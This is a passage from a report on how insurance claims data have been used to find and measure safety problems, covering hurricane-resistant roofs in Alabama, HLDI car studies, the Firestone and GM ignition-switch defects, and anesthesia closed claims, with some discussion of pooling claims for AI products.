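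Alabama promoted the FORTIFIED standard after private insurers stopped selling wind coverage in the south of the state, beginning with Hurricane Ivan in 2004, according to Scientific American's *Hurricane-Resistant Building Code Helped Protect Alabama from Sally's Winds*. The state now pays homeowners to replace their roofs and requires most insurers to cut the wind portion of the premium by 20% to 50% for FORTIFIED houses. Laboratory tests and catastrophe models had predicted that the standard would reduce wind losses by 20% to 50%, but many insurers doubted this because no hurricane had tested the standard.

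Hurricane Sally, a Category 2 storm, struck Alabama in September 2020. Insurers soon told the state's regulator that roofs built to the FORTIFIED standard had performed very well, but the regulator could not publish most of their data because it was proprietary. In 2024 the regulator ordered insurers to supply their policy and claims records. The Alabama Department of Insurance and the Center for Risk and Insurance Research published the resulting study, *Performance of IBHS FORTIFIED Home Construction in Hurricane Sally* (2025), more than four and a half years after the storm.

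Collecting comparable data was difficult even for one storm in two counties. Before issuing the order, the researchers met with the largest insurers to find out which useful facts they all recorded. They then limited the study to houses south of Interstate 10, because insurers would have had to gather some of the information by hand. Eighty-six companies responded. After removing mobile homes, policies without wind coverage and other unsuitable records, the researchers had 40,195 policies left.

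Another problem was that FORTIFIED houses are not designed to withstand falling trees, which caused 46% of the claims. Some insurers identified these claims by searching the text of each file for the word "tree".

In the closest comparison, the researchers left out tree claims and matched each FORTIFIED house with the nearest conventional house, no more than a quarter of a mile away. Matching nearby houses mattered because FORTIFIED houses tended to stand where the wind was stronger. The researchers did the same for houses that met local codes similar to FORTIFIED but had no IBHS designation.

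| Type of house | Houses | Claims | Claims from the same number of conventional neighbors | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTIFIED Roof | 1,558 | 75 | 277 | 73% |
| FORTIFIED Gold | 5,150 | 290 | 1,228 | 76% |
| Local code similar to Roof | 6,411 | 761 | 1,149 | 34% |
| Local code similar to Gold | 460 | 27 | 80 | 66% |

The claims from FORTIFIED houses were also smaller relative to the value of the house, by 15% for Roof and 24% for Gold. The simple averages, with no matching and with tree claims included, also showed fewer claims, by 56% for Roof and 70% for Gold.

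The most surprising result in the table is that the houses in the third row did much worse than FORTIFIED Roof houses, though they had to meet nearly the same requirements. Municipal inspectors checked the third-row houses, and the researchers suspect that FORTIFIED's stricter inspections made the difference. That would fit what happened in Hurricane Andrew, but they could not test it. Houses built to the Gold-like codes, which did not get the extra inspections, did about as well as FORTIFIED Gold houses, although 27 claims are not many to judge by. Owners who earn a designation may also take better care of their houses.

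Roof age also complicates the comparison. The area's first FORTIFIED houses dated from only about a decade before Sally, while a conventional neighbor could have had a much older roof. The researchers left roof age for a later report, but newness probably does not explain the whole 73% reduction in claims, because the local-code roofs were fairly new too and those houses had only 34% fewer claims than their neighbors.

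The researchers estimate that insurers would have saved $99.9 million of the $149.3 million they paid if every conventional house had had a FORTIFIED roof. This estimate is probably somewhat too high, because it applies reductions measured partly without tree claims to a total that includes tree damage.

The Alabama claims tested a remedy for a known hazard, since engineers already understood how wind and rain get through a roof. Lars Powell, who directs the research center, said that "perhaps the most important finding" was that the results agreed with the laboratory tests and models, according to the Oklahoma Insurance Department. The reductions were in fact larger than predicted, with the matched Roof houses costing insurers 76% less per policy than their neighbors. Insurers can now rely more on the tests when they price the next improvement, without waiting for another hurricane.

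### Harms that cost insurers little

Insurers have a reason to prevent the losses they pay for, and less reason to prevent others. CSIS notes that it is uncomfortable to leave safety standards to unelected private companies that need not look beyond their own losses. *Fifty Years of a Civilizing Force* (Brearley, 1916) recounts that the National Board grew out of an 1866 motion about uniform rates and commissions.

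Asbestos is the clearest example. It resists fire, and the work of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the National Board and other fire experts helped make it popular in houses and schools. But its fibers can kill people who inhale them, often decades later. UL maintains that asbestos also saved many lives, which may be true. Fire insurers did not pay for lung disease, so even perfect records of their claims would have contained no warning about it.

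Insurers could also exclude a hazard instead of fixing it. Atkinson's mutuals knew that piles of bituminous coal sometimes caught fire on their own. Only one variety had never done so, and requiring it would have given its owners a monopoly. The mutuals therefore stopped covering the coal but still covered the buildings around it. A fire that destroyed only coal would no longer produce a claim.

Pressure to protect people in older buildings came from the public. In 1946, fires at the LaSalle Hotel in Chicago and the Winecoff Hotel in Atlanta killed about 180 people. Until then, building codes had not imposed new restrictions on existing buildings. Evans, the National Board's engineer, said the Board drafted such rules after the fires to satisfy public demand.

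Brearley answered this kind of criticism by arguing that self-interest tends toward public service once a business takes a broad enough view of it. The National Board's general manager endorsed the book, so this was close to an official position. CSIS argues more convincingly that the practical alternative is often no rule at all, because legislatures act too slowly or cannot agree. That argument is persuasive for wiring and roofs, where insurers pay for much of the damage that a good standard prevents, but it does not help with asbestos. Car insurers pay for injuries as well as damaged vehicles, and they went on to fund the crash-test ratings that have shaped car design for decades.

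## Cars: pooled claims at the Highway Loss Data Institute

The most developed pool of insurance claims for safety research belongs to the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an American nonprofit funded by car insurers. In *ADAS and Automated Driving*, Moore (2025), HLDI's chief insurance operations officer, lists State Farm, GEICO, Progressive and dozens of smaller companies among its supporters. Some of them send HLDI records of their policies and claims. In *Auto insurance*, Huang, an HLDI analyst, writes that these contributors account for more than 85% of the US market for private passenger vehicles. The pool excludes vehicles insured for commercial use.

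Members can use the pooled data. The public gets many of the studies and a yearly comparison of makes and models, but IIHS's *Collision summary 2025* summarizes a longer report that only members receive. The published figures compare cars rather than insurers, which probably makes insurers more willing to share their data.

HLDI's sister organization, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), has the same funders but does different work. It crashes cars in a laboratory, tests their braking systems on a track, publishes ratings and studies police reports.

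### From a claim to a rate

Suppose the driver of a 2019 Mazda backs into a parked car, and the insurer pays for the other car's dented door. HLDI gets a record of the claim with the Mazda's vehicle identification number (VIN). The VIN identifies the model and year, but not whether the buyer paid extra for optional safety features, so HLDI needs that information from the manufacturer. Mazda supplied a list of VINs and the features on each car for HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025), which used cars missing from the list as the comparison group.

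The policy records show exposure, meaning how long vehicles were insured. The Mazda study covered 11.3 million insured vehicle years of collision insurance, which pays for damage to the policyholder's own car.

Simply comparing cars with and without a feature could be misleading. For example, young drivers might have 100 claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years and older drivers 50, and a new feature might have no effect on either group. If young people drove 10% of the cars with the feature and 30% of the cars without it, the two claim rates would be 55 and 65, and the feature would appear to prevent about 15% of claims.

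HLDI uses regression to separate a feature's effect from these differences. Its model multiplies exposure by a factor for each characteristic of the car, driver and place, and finds the factors that best fit the claims. The Mazda study adjusted for the car's model and year, the calendar year, the state, the number of registered vehicles per square mile, and the driver's age, gender, marital status and risk category. For collision claims it also adjusted for the deductible.

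These adjustments don't fully account for mileage or temperament. An insured vehicle year measures time, not distance, so a car that spends most of the year in a garage counts as much as one driven daily. Huang suspects that this partly explains the low claim frequency of luxury and sports cars. Two drivers of the same age and marital status may also drive very differently. Huang notes that the Dodge Challenger seems to attract aggressive drivers.

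### The Hyundai and Kia thefts

An immobilizer is an electronic device that stops an engine from starting without the right key. HLDI had published evidence since 1996 that immobilizers reduce theft. In 2013 it found that thieves sometimes targeted older Honda Civics and Accords that lacked them. But immobilizers were standard on only 26% of Hyundai and Kia's 2015 model lines, compared with 96% of other manufacturers'. The weakness was therefore well known before thieves began to exploit it on a large scale.

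In 2019, theft claims for recent Hyundais and Kias were about as frequent as for other makes. The rates diverged slightly in the first half of 2020, and a year later the Hyundai and Kia rate was almost 80% higher than that of other makes. HLDI's *Hyundai and Kia theft losses* (2021) reported the surge that December, using data through June.

The increase was much larger in some states than the national figure suggests. Among cars without standard immobilizers, theft claims in the first half of 2021 were about 33 times as frequent in Wisconsin as two years earlier, and about 16 times as frequent in Colorado. In the other states combined, they rose 35%. Some of that smaller increase may have come from the pandemic's economic effects or a wave of catalytic converter thefts, so HLDI's comparison with other makes was important.

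Police in Wisconsin almost certainly noticed the thefts before HLDI published anything, because owners report stolen cars to them and a thirtyfold increase is hard to miss. IIHS's *Hyundais, Kias are easy targets amid boom in vehicle thefts* refers to news reports and police advisories. The public may have waited longer for the national comparison, because HLDI marked its December bulletin for restricted distribution. FOX6's *Hyundais and Kias stolen nearly twice as often as other vehicles* still called the analysis new shortly before Hyundai began selling a security kit on October 1, apparently in 2022.

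Even a single insurer could have detected the Wisconsin surge. If it covered 2,000 of these cars there and normally received one theft claim per 1,000 insured vehicle years, it would expect one claim in six months, but at the 2021 rate it would get about 33. Pooled data were more useful for finding out whether the problem extended to other states and makes. This is worth knowing early because theft spikes often begin in one region and may spread later, according to HLDI's *High-theft vehicles revisited* (2022).

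The pool could also have produced a warning sooner. *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (Huang, 2025) charts the claims by month and shows the Hyundai and Kia rate climbing from mid-2020. Someone who searched the records every month by state and model might have spotted the surge around the start of 2021, depending on how quickly insurers sent in their data.

Hyundai and Kia had already made immobilizers standard on 78% of their 2021 model lines. For older cars, they introduced a software update in February 2023, fourteen months after HLDI's bulletin. If the driver locks an updated car with the key fob, it will not start without a key in the ignition. The manufacturers gave HLDI the VINs of the eligible cars and the date of each update, which HLDI needed to tell updated cars from unmodified ones.

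Updated cars had 46% fewer theft claims than eligible cars without the update, after the usual adjustments. But they had 50% more vandalism claims, possibly because thieves broke in and then failed to start the engine. An analyst who counted only theft claims would have overstated the benefit. As with the Alabama roofs, the owners who got the update may have been more careful, which could explain part of the difference in theft claims.

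By December 2024, theft claims for all eligible cars had fallen by about 70% from their mid-2023 peak, to 10 or 11 per 1,000 insured vehicle years. The average for all makes was below three. The theft claim rate also fell during 2024 for cars without the update, which suggests that thieves were losing interest in these makes or could not tell which cars had the update.

HLDI also had to work around incomplete theft records, because most insurers do not tell it whether a thief took the whole car, a part or a bag from the back seat. It therefore compares each payment with what insurers pay when a similar car is damaged beyond repair, and counts a payment near that amount as the theft of a whole car. By this measure, the update reduced thefts of whole cars by 52%. Analysts might infer some missing details from pooled AI claims in a similar way, but only where the size of a loss indicates its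 cause.

### Which driver assistance features reduce claims

HLDI's newest major results on driver assistance come from the Mazda study, which IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) summarized in March. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision. Most of Mazda's other features come only in bundles, so HLDI often had to estimate the effect of each bundle as a whole. The table compares claims for damage and injuries that drivers caused to others.

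| Features | Property damage claims | Injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| Front automatic braking with collision warning | 13% fewer | 9% fewer |
| Largest bundle, with newer front braking, rear braking, lane assistance and other features | 39% fewer | 21% fewer, but not statistically significant |
| Blind spot detection with an alert for cross traffic when reversing | Almost 10% fewer | 13% fewer |

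Rear automatic braking noticeably reduced claims because it prevents low-speed parking accidents, which make up most claims. A system that monitors drivers for fatigue brought no further reduction, perhaps because it works only after about 20 minutes at higher speeds. HLDI found no clear benefit from a system that recognizes traffic signs, but few cars had it.

Most of the features were associated with a higher average cost per claim. Sensors are expensive to replace, and when braking systems prevent cheap accidents, the remaining ones cost more on average. All the bundles still reduced the total cost of damage to other people's property. Someone who looked only at the average cost per claim might have concluded that automatic braking was making cars worse.

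Police records support the findings on braking. CollisionWeek's *Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) describes a study of 98 million vehicles by the PARTS partnership. The study found up to 52% fewer front-to-rear crashes among newer models with automatic braking. Claims show a smaller reduction partly because they include every kind of crash. In Moore's slides, front-to-rear crashes account for 41% of repair estimates. If braking systems prevented half of those and nothing else, total claims would fall by about 20%.

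### What claims reveal about partial automation

Partial automation keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. HLDI studied Nissan Rogues from 2017–19 and BMW and Mini cars from 2013–17 and found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes (IIHS, 2024). Rogues with automatic braking and collision warning had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, and adding Nissan's partial automation system, ProPILOT Assist, did not reduce those claims further. BMW's system brought no statistically significant improvement either.

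But the claims did not show whether the driver had switched the system on or what kind of road the car was on. Most drivers use partial automation only occasionally, mainly on highways, so any benefit or danger could be hard to detect among thousands of parking accidents.

Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore turned to police reports from 17 states, which include the type of road and crash. She found no clear evidence of a safety benefit. Rogues with ProPILOT did have 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, compared with 54% fewer for those that had automatic braking and adaptive cruise control but not ProPILOT. But the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system. It was also largest in the dark, and Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have good headlights. The systems in these studies are now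 old, so newer ones may do better.

HLDI's method is also poorly suited to rare, severe failures. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Ford cars using the BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. Two crashes would barely change a claim rate, but federal investigators could examine each one in detail.

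IIHS's *On vehicle automation, federal regulators have some catching up to do* recounts a 2017 proposal for a federal database of cars with partial automation. Researchers could link the database to HLDI's claims to identify these cars, but they would still need data from the car to know whether the system was on.

### From claims to ratings and rules

Claims studies can influence manufacturers through IIHS, which has rated front crash prevention systems since the 2013 models. In 2016, IIHS and the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, persuaded 20 automakers to promise automatic braking on at least 95% of their new light vehicles. A system counted if it slowed the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. IIHS already required that performance for an "advanced" rating, so its test became the industry's minimum. The last manufacturer met the final target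 in 2026, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

Federal rules have moved more slowly. In 2024 the government issued a much stricter standard that requires cars to avoid hitting other vehicles at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in the dark. Automakers were to comply by September 2029, but NHTSA has proposed extending the deadline to September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The agency cites tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light. A safety group quoted in Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary.

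HLDI deserves only part of the credit for the safety gain. Engineers had to invent automatic braking, and automakers had to sell cars with it, before HLDI had any claims to study. When IIHS introduced a harder test in 2024, it added motorcycles and truck trailers as targets, and the crash figures Moore presented with the test came from police reports and fatal crash data rather than insurance claims. Some automakers would have installed the systems even without a pledge.

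The pledge may have sped up the adoption of autobrake by several years, though with a weaker standard than the federal one. IIHS expected it to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025, according to Automotive Fleet's *Ford and Honda Meet Autobrake Pledge to Boost Safety* (2021). That forecast is modest, given that the PARTS study alone included 21.2 million crashes.

New features also take a long time to spread. Moore assumes in the slides that 32.4% of vehicles on the road have front automatic braking. If each of those has 13% fewer property damage claims, as with the basic Mazda bundle, the total across all vehicles falls by only about 4%. US traffic deaths fell by 6.7% in 2025, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), but braking systems explain at most part of that fall, and claims data explains even less.

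### Which AI products could have a similar pool

Four conditions made HLDI's work much easier, and most AI products lack at least two of them.

| Condition | Cars | AI agents in businesses | Chatbots for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common identifier | The VIN | A model name, but no shared code for an agent's tools, instructions and permissions | A model name, which a user may not know |
| Known exposure | Insured vehicle years | Usage logs, if providers or customers share them | Usage logs, if providers share them |
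| Frequent small claims | Yes | Many small losses fall below the retention | Few, since most users have no policy that clearly applies |
| Compulsory insurance | Liability insurance in nearly every state | Generally not | No |

Driver assistance meets all four conditions because it is part of a car, and fully driverless cars nearly do. Even for cars, the law seldom requires comprehensive insurance, which covers theft, so the Hyundai and Kia figures omit stolen cars whose owners had only liability insurance.

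For business agents, the identifier and the exposure look easier to fix than the other two. Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so a pool could cover most of the market with data from only a few providers. They suggest that insurers work with these providers to track policyholders' use of AI, and that the industry set up a research body like IIHS. The providers would also have to share the date of each model update, as Hyundai and Kia did. Customers can also change an agent's instructions or permissions, and the model provider may not know why.

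Collecting claims quickly enough would be a harder problem. The Nissan and BMW studies covered cars that had been on the road for years, which gave HLDI time to gather enough. A company may replace the model behind its agent within months, and few people might still be using the old model by the time a pool had enough claims to judge it.

Most HLDI studies also test whether a known feature changes the number of claims. Looking for an unknown defect is harder, because nobody can give the analyst a list of the affected cars in advance. Insurers faced that problem in the 1990s, when they began receiving claims for failed Firestone tires.

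## Firestone tires: a warning from claims that the regulator missed

In June 1998 a claims representative phoned State Farm's headquarters in Illinois about a Firestone ATX tire that had lost its tread. Three more calls about ATX tires came in July. Samuel Boyden, an analyst who collected such reports, searched older reports and found 17 similar cases. Of the 21 cases, 14 involved Ford Explorers, and two people had died. On July 22 Boyden e-mailed a summary to the regulator, NHTSA.

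NHTSA opened an investigation on May 2, 2000, more than 21 months later, and Firestone announced a recall of 14.4 million tires on August 9. By October 2001 the known toll had passed 200 deaths and 800 injuries, according to *Review of the Office of Defects Investigation* (2002), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General. In September 2000, Boyden and NHTSA's head testified about the delay at hearings published by the House Committee on Commerce (2001).

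### Why State Farm knew about the tires

State Farm had a financial reason to find out why its customers crashed. If a faulty product caused a loss, the company could pay the customer and then recover the money from the manufacturer, a process called subrogation. Its claims representatives therefore watched for product faults and phoned headquarters to ask whether there was already a recall or investigation. Headquarters kept the details of each call. The car insurers' claims pool probably could not have found the same pattern, because a vehicle identification number does not identify the brand of tire.

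The 21 reports were only some of State Farm's claims for these tires, since representatives decided for themselves whether to call. State Farm received two or three such reports a year before 1998, then 14 in 1998 and 35 in 1999. Some of that growth may have come from representatives who had heard about the problem, or from the growing number of these tires on the road.

Boyden gave NHTSA the new figures by phone in mid-1999 and again on December 2, which brought the total to 66. State Farm logged only the December call, and NHTSA had no record of either. However, Insurance Journal (2000) reported that a State Farm spokesman had mentioned the mid-1999 call to reporters before the hearings.

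The spokesman also said that State Farm had not alerted Firestone to the trend and had only asked it for repayment in individual cases. Firestone could have found the trend in its own files. Claims against the company over these tires, some from insurers, had risen from 16 in 1992 to 772 in 1999. Its factory in Decatur, Illinois, made 17% to 18% of the tires but accounted for 57% of the tread separations in 1999, so a Decatur tire was roughly six times as likely to lose its tread as one from another factory.

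Firestone told Congress that it had not analyzed its claims for unusual trends until the summer of 2000, but committee staff found documents suggesting that it had analyzed claims from 1998. Ford gained access to the claims in late July 2000. Within days, an analysis led mainly by Ford revealed the pattern that prompted the recall.

### Why 66 claims and 46 complaints led to nothing

By the end of 1999, NHTSA had received 46 reports about the tires from other sources. These came in over nine years, during which Firestone made about 47 million of the tires. Sue Bailey, who had been running NHTSA for three weeks, told Congress that these numbers had not justified an investigation, because every kind of tire can fail from wear or a road hazard.

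Most people replace a failed tire without telling the government, so one report per million tires doesn't show that failures were rare. State Farm insured only about one car in five, yet its list was longer than NHTSA's national one. Comparing the ATX with other tires in the same records would have been more useful than counting reports per million tires, and Boyden had seen no similar trend for any other tire.

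NHTSA also seems never to have combined the two lists. To protect its customers' privacy, State Farm removed names and VINs from the reports it sent, so an investigator who wanted to know more had to ask State Farm to contact the customer. Boyden did not believe that NHTSA entered such reports in its public database. If the 66 claims and 46 complaints all described different incidents, NHTSA had heard of 112 incidents by December 1999, more than the 90 complaints it counted when it finally opened an investigation.

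Clarence Ditlow, who ran a consumer group called the Center for Auto Safety, testified that NHTSA often opened investigations after as few as two complaints. He compared the case with the Firestone 500, a tire recalled in 1978 after 14,000 complaints and 41 deaths. By the end of August 2000, the newer tires had produced 1,400 complaints and 88 deaths, about 20 times as many deaths per complaint. Many of the newer tires were on sport utility vehicles, which are more likely than ordinary cars to roll over when a tire fails. A complaint threshold based on the Firestone 500 would have been far too high for the newer tires.

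Even so, NHTSA could have defended a decision not to investigate in July 1998, when it had 21 failures spread over several years and no explanation for them. The lack of a reply is harder to defend. Bailey first testified that an analyst had assessed the e-mail and written a memo about it, but later in the hearing corrected this, saying that NHTSA staff had written the memo in August 2000 and that the analyst did not remember receiving the e-mail.

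Boyden usually spoke to a liaison at NHTSA, and the tires were one of several subjects in each call. State Farm and NHTSA exchanged information on about 150 investigations and evaluations a year. Five people at NHTSA screened 40,000 to 50,000 complaints a year. Nobody seems to have had a duty to answer an insurer who reported a trend.

A Houston television station, KHOU, finally drew attention to the tires with a broadcast on February 7, 2000. Complaints to NHTSA then rose quickly:

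| Date in 2000 | Complaints | Deaths reported |
|---|---|---|
| May 2 | 90 | 4 |
| August 1 | 193 | 21 |
| August 9 | More than 300 | 46 |
| August 31 | 1,400 | 88 |

Complaints rose fifteenfold in four months because people had heard about the problem and were reporting old failures as well as new ones. State Farm's claim count had more than doubled in 1999, before the publicity. Lawsuits were also ahead of the complaints. By May 2000, suits and notices of suits against the companies involved at least 35 deaths, according to testimony from the consumer group Public Citizen, while NHTSA knew of four.

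### What manufacturers now have to report

Congress responded in October 2000 with the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability and Documentation Act, or TREAD Act. The act nearly doubled the annual budget of NHTSA's defects office, to $16.1 million, and required NHTSA to make manufacturers report possible signs of defects. NHTSA (2002) issued the detailed rule in July 2002, and the large tire makers' data began to arrive in December 2003.

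Manufacturers send this "early warning" data every quarter:

| Type of record | What NHTSA receives |
|---|---|
| Claims and notices of deaths or injuries | An entry for every incident, even if it involves no listed component |
| Property damage claims | A count |
| Warranty claims | A count |
| Consumer complaints | A count |
| Field reports from dealers | A count |
| Other field reports, such as those by a manufacturer's own employees | A copy of each report that involves a listed component or condition |

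The claims in the table are demands on the manufacturer, so they include some from injured people who never contacted an insurer. Manufacturers give each record a code for a component or condition. Vehicles have 24 codes, including steering, electrical, air bags and fire. Tires have three, for the tread, sidewall and bead (the edge that grips the wheel).

Manufacturers must now also report recalls of similar vehicles abroad. When Ford replaced Firestone tires on Explorers in Saudi Arabia and nearby countries in 1999, the law did not require it to tell NHTSA.

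The TREAD Act ordered a study of whether regular data from insurers would help, but it did not require them to report anything. NHTSA asked the public for comments, and in January 2001 insurers' trade associations replied that the industry did not keep information useful for early warning, according to Insurance Journal (2001). Their claim had some merit, since State Farm's list had come from phone calls rather than from a standard code. But they also had an interest in avoiding a new reporting duty, and Boyden had just shown that an insurer could collect such information. NHTSA concluded that some insurance data might help, such as records of fires that did not follow a crash. In a 2002 audit, the inspector general urged NHTSA to find ways to use more sources, because its own database held less than 10% of the complaints that manufacturers received.

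Confidentiality also caused a dispute. *The Number of Tire Age Recommendations Grows*, a blog post by the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies, accuses NHTSA of breaking a promise to publish part of the data and mentions a lawsuit to obtain it. An NHTSA spokesman said releasing everything would have "a chilling effect". Under the rules NHTSA later adopted, the public can see claims for deaths, injuries and property damage, but not data on warranty claims, consumer complaints or field reports.

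The system had an early success with tires. NHTSA says its study of the new data contributed to a 2004 recall of some Firestone Steeltex tires, within months of the first reports. Tires suit this kind of monitoring because they have few parts and because their makers also report how many they produce, so NHTSA can calculate a rate.

### The ignition switch

Cars are harder to monitor. An average car may have more than 15,000 components, which manufacturers have to fit into the 24 codes. In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position if the driver's knee brushed the keys or the car hit a bump. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. By June 2015, GM's compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths.

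NHTSA had been receiving evidence of the fault for more than a decade. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) traces how GM and NHTSA's contractors coded it:

| Date | What the record described | Code |
|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | A Saturn Ion's engine stops when the driver's knee hits the keys | "Unknown or other" and headlight switch |
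| March 2005 | A Chevrolet Cobalt stalls on a highway when a GM employee's knee hits the key holder | Engine and engine cooling |
| February 2007 | A GM service bulletin warns that drivers can turn the key by accident | Steering |
| May 2007 | A Pontiac Solstice shuts off when a GM employee's knee hits the key ring | Electrical |
| 2007 | A police report on a fatal Cobalt crash points to the switch and the air bags | No listed component |

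NHTSA's contractors chose the codes in the first row, and GM chose the others. An analyst who counted records by code would have seen several small problems instead of one large one. The Canadian water damage claims had the opposite problem, because one code covered different causes. AI claims that share a cause may also be split across several codes, as these records were.

The Wisconsin state trooper who wrote the police report in the last row had searched NHTSA's public website, found five complaints about Cobalt ignition switches turning off, and concluded that the key had probably slipped and disabled the air bags. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the report in 2007, and neither recorded this explanation. This is a good argument for publishing complaints, since an outsider used them to make a connection that the agency's staff missed.

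In September 2007 an NHTSA screener proposed investigating air bags that had failed to inflate in Cobalts and Ions, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. A panel declined in November without recording its reasons. Staff later told the auditors that the panel had misunderstood how the air bags worked. NHTSA's head of enforcement still wanted more information quickly. The screener was supposed to monitor the problem but left in 2008, and nobody took over.

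Claims gave a stronger warning than complaints. In 2011 NHTSA compared 22 vehicles with possible air bag problems. The Cobalt ranked only 15th for consumer complaints, but second for injuries and fourth for deaths in the manufacturers' reports. The number of Cobalts on the road does not explain the gap, because more cars should also produce more complaints. Between 2003 and the recall, only three of the 9,266 complaints about the recalled models mentioned a death, whereas about 90 of GM's roughly 2,000 death and injury reports did. Many of those 90 crashes probably had other causes, but they gave investigators far more deaths to examine than the three complaints did.

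### What the auditors found in 2015

NHTSA's defects office ran its statistical tests without working out what the results would look like if no car had a defect, so its staff could not tell a signal from chance. For example, an analyst who ranks 5,000 combinations of car model and component by how fast their complaints are rising will always find a top 50 to study, even in a quarter with no new defects. The staff who interpreted the results told the auditors that they had no training in statistics.

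Some reports never reached the tests because in 2012 GM began submitting most of its documents as .docx files, which NHTSA's software for sorting field reports could not read. Staff noticed the problem only after the recall. The auditors thought that 13 field reports from 2012 and 2013, which GM had coded as air bag problems, might involve the switch. Staff had reviewed only one of them.

NHTSA's defects office relied on what its director called the "honor system" and had never used its power to inspect manufacturers' records. One carmaker left about 1,700 death and injury claims out of its reports. NHTSA staff asked the company about inconsistencies in late 2011 or early 2012, but the agency took no enforcement action until the company admitted the omission in October 2014. Staff also said some manufacturers used phrases such as "strange odor" to avoid coding an incident as a fire.

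Consumer complaints remained the main source of leads. One employee screened about 330 a day and spent roughly half of each day on other work, which left about 45 seconds per complaint. The screener passed about 10% of them to eight colleagues for a closer look. For complaints about the cars with the faulty switch, the share was 3% in the last year or so before the recall.

The office also preferred cases that it expected to end in recalls. About 70% of its investigations in 2011 and 2012 did, and one division chief worried that opening too many without a recall would hurt the agency's credibility with manufacturers. A rate that high can mean that investigators choose well or that they wait too long. Early warnings are uncertain, so an office that acts on them has to accept more investigations that find nothing.

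### Changes since the audit

NHTSA agreed to all 17 auditors' recommendations. These included checking how manufacturers choose codes, working out which test scores are statistically significant, and making someone responsible for each problem the office decides to monitor. NHTSA said it was already following up every early warning report of a death and looking for cases where a fault in one part of a car disables another.

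The defects office introduced new procedures in 2020. Auditors then reviewed the office for at least the sixth time since the Firestone recall, to examine whether it had adequate tools, processes and resources (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2023). The reporting system has changed more slowly. Congress ordered NHTSA to study how to make the data more useful, and the agency responded with *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data* (2023). The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, objected that NHTSA's recommended changes would divert manufacturers' resources and probably make defects harder to find.

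The TREAD Act fixed only part of what went wrong in 1998. It gave NHTSA a legal right to regular data and more money to study it, but acting on the ignition switch evidence still required someone who understood air bags and was responsible for following the problem until it was resolved. If insurers pool AI claims, they will need to decide in advance who receives an alert, how soon the recipient must reply, and who can obtain the details they removed for privacy. The recipient will also need enough staff who understand AI systems, because a claims analyst like Boyden can spot a trend without being able to explain it.

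## Anesthesia: learning causes from closed malpractice claims

In 1984 the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) began a project to learn how anesthesia injures patients by reading insurers' malpractice files. The society's members made up 3% of insured doctors but accounted for 11% of the money insurers paid for patient injuries, and their premiums were rising sharply. The project's director, Cheney (1999), wrote in *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* that the society hoped fewer injuries would lead to fewer claims and then to lower premiums.

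Where State Farm relied on a claims analyst, the Closed Claims Project has practicing anesthesiologists read the files.

### From a lawsuit to a standard form

Suppose a patient suffers brain damage during an operation and the family sues. Over the next few years, the insurer collects the hospital's records, the anesthesia chart, staff statements, outside experts' opinions and summaries of sworn testimony. After the insurer closes the file, a volunteer anesthesiologist visits its office to read it.

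The volunteer fills in a standard form about the patient, the operation, the order of events, the injury and any payment. The volunteer also judges whether the care was adequate and writes a summary. One of the project's own anesthesiologists checks the judgments about the cause and the quality of care, and asks a colleague to review any that seem doubtful. If they still disagree, the project's three physician investigators discuss the claim and decide.

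The database omits the location and the names of the patient, doctor, hospital and insurer, and nobody can trace an entry back to its file. Insurers might not have opened their files without this anonymity. But researchers can't go back to a file to answer a new question, or check whether the same injury appears in another database.

A short incident report usually gives one person's account, but in a malpractice suit each side can hire experts to argue about what caused the injury, and lawyers can obtain records that a hospital would not have volunteered. *Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution* (Posner, 2001) reports that lawsuits produced 82% of the claims in the project's database. The witnesses are often defending themselves, so the files are not neutral. Cheney adds that insurers collected the information to resolve claims rather than to study safety, so accounts may conflict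 and facts may be missing. The project leaves out any claim whose events a reviewer cannot reconstruct.

Malpractice records contain much less detail without the claim file. The National Practitioner Data Bank is a federal record of malpractice payments. Its public data include a code for objects left inside patients, but no narrative of any case, according to *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events*. The data bank also omits claims that closed without payment, which the Closed Claims Project includes. Unpaid claims can be poorly documented even when a database includes them. *Beyond complication rates*, a study of neurosurgery claims in Norway's no-fault compensation system, found that officials coded causes more completely for granted claims than for denied ones.

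### Fourteen cardiac arrests

The project made its clearest discovery in its first 900 claims. In 14 of them, a young, healthy patient's heart suddenly stopped during surgery under spinal anesthesia, an injection near the spinal cord that numbs the lower body. The staff responded appropriately every time, but six patients died and the other eight suffered permanent brain damage.

The researchers suspected that the anesthetic had blocked the nerves that help maintain blood pressure, and that chest compressions therefore pushed too little blood to the brain. They recommended giving epinephrine as soon as the patient's pulse and blood pressure fell severely. Doctors elsewhere later confirmed that these collapses come on suddenly and that early drug treatment works.

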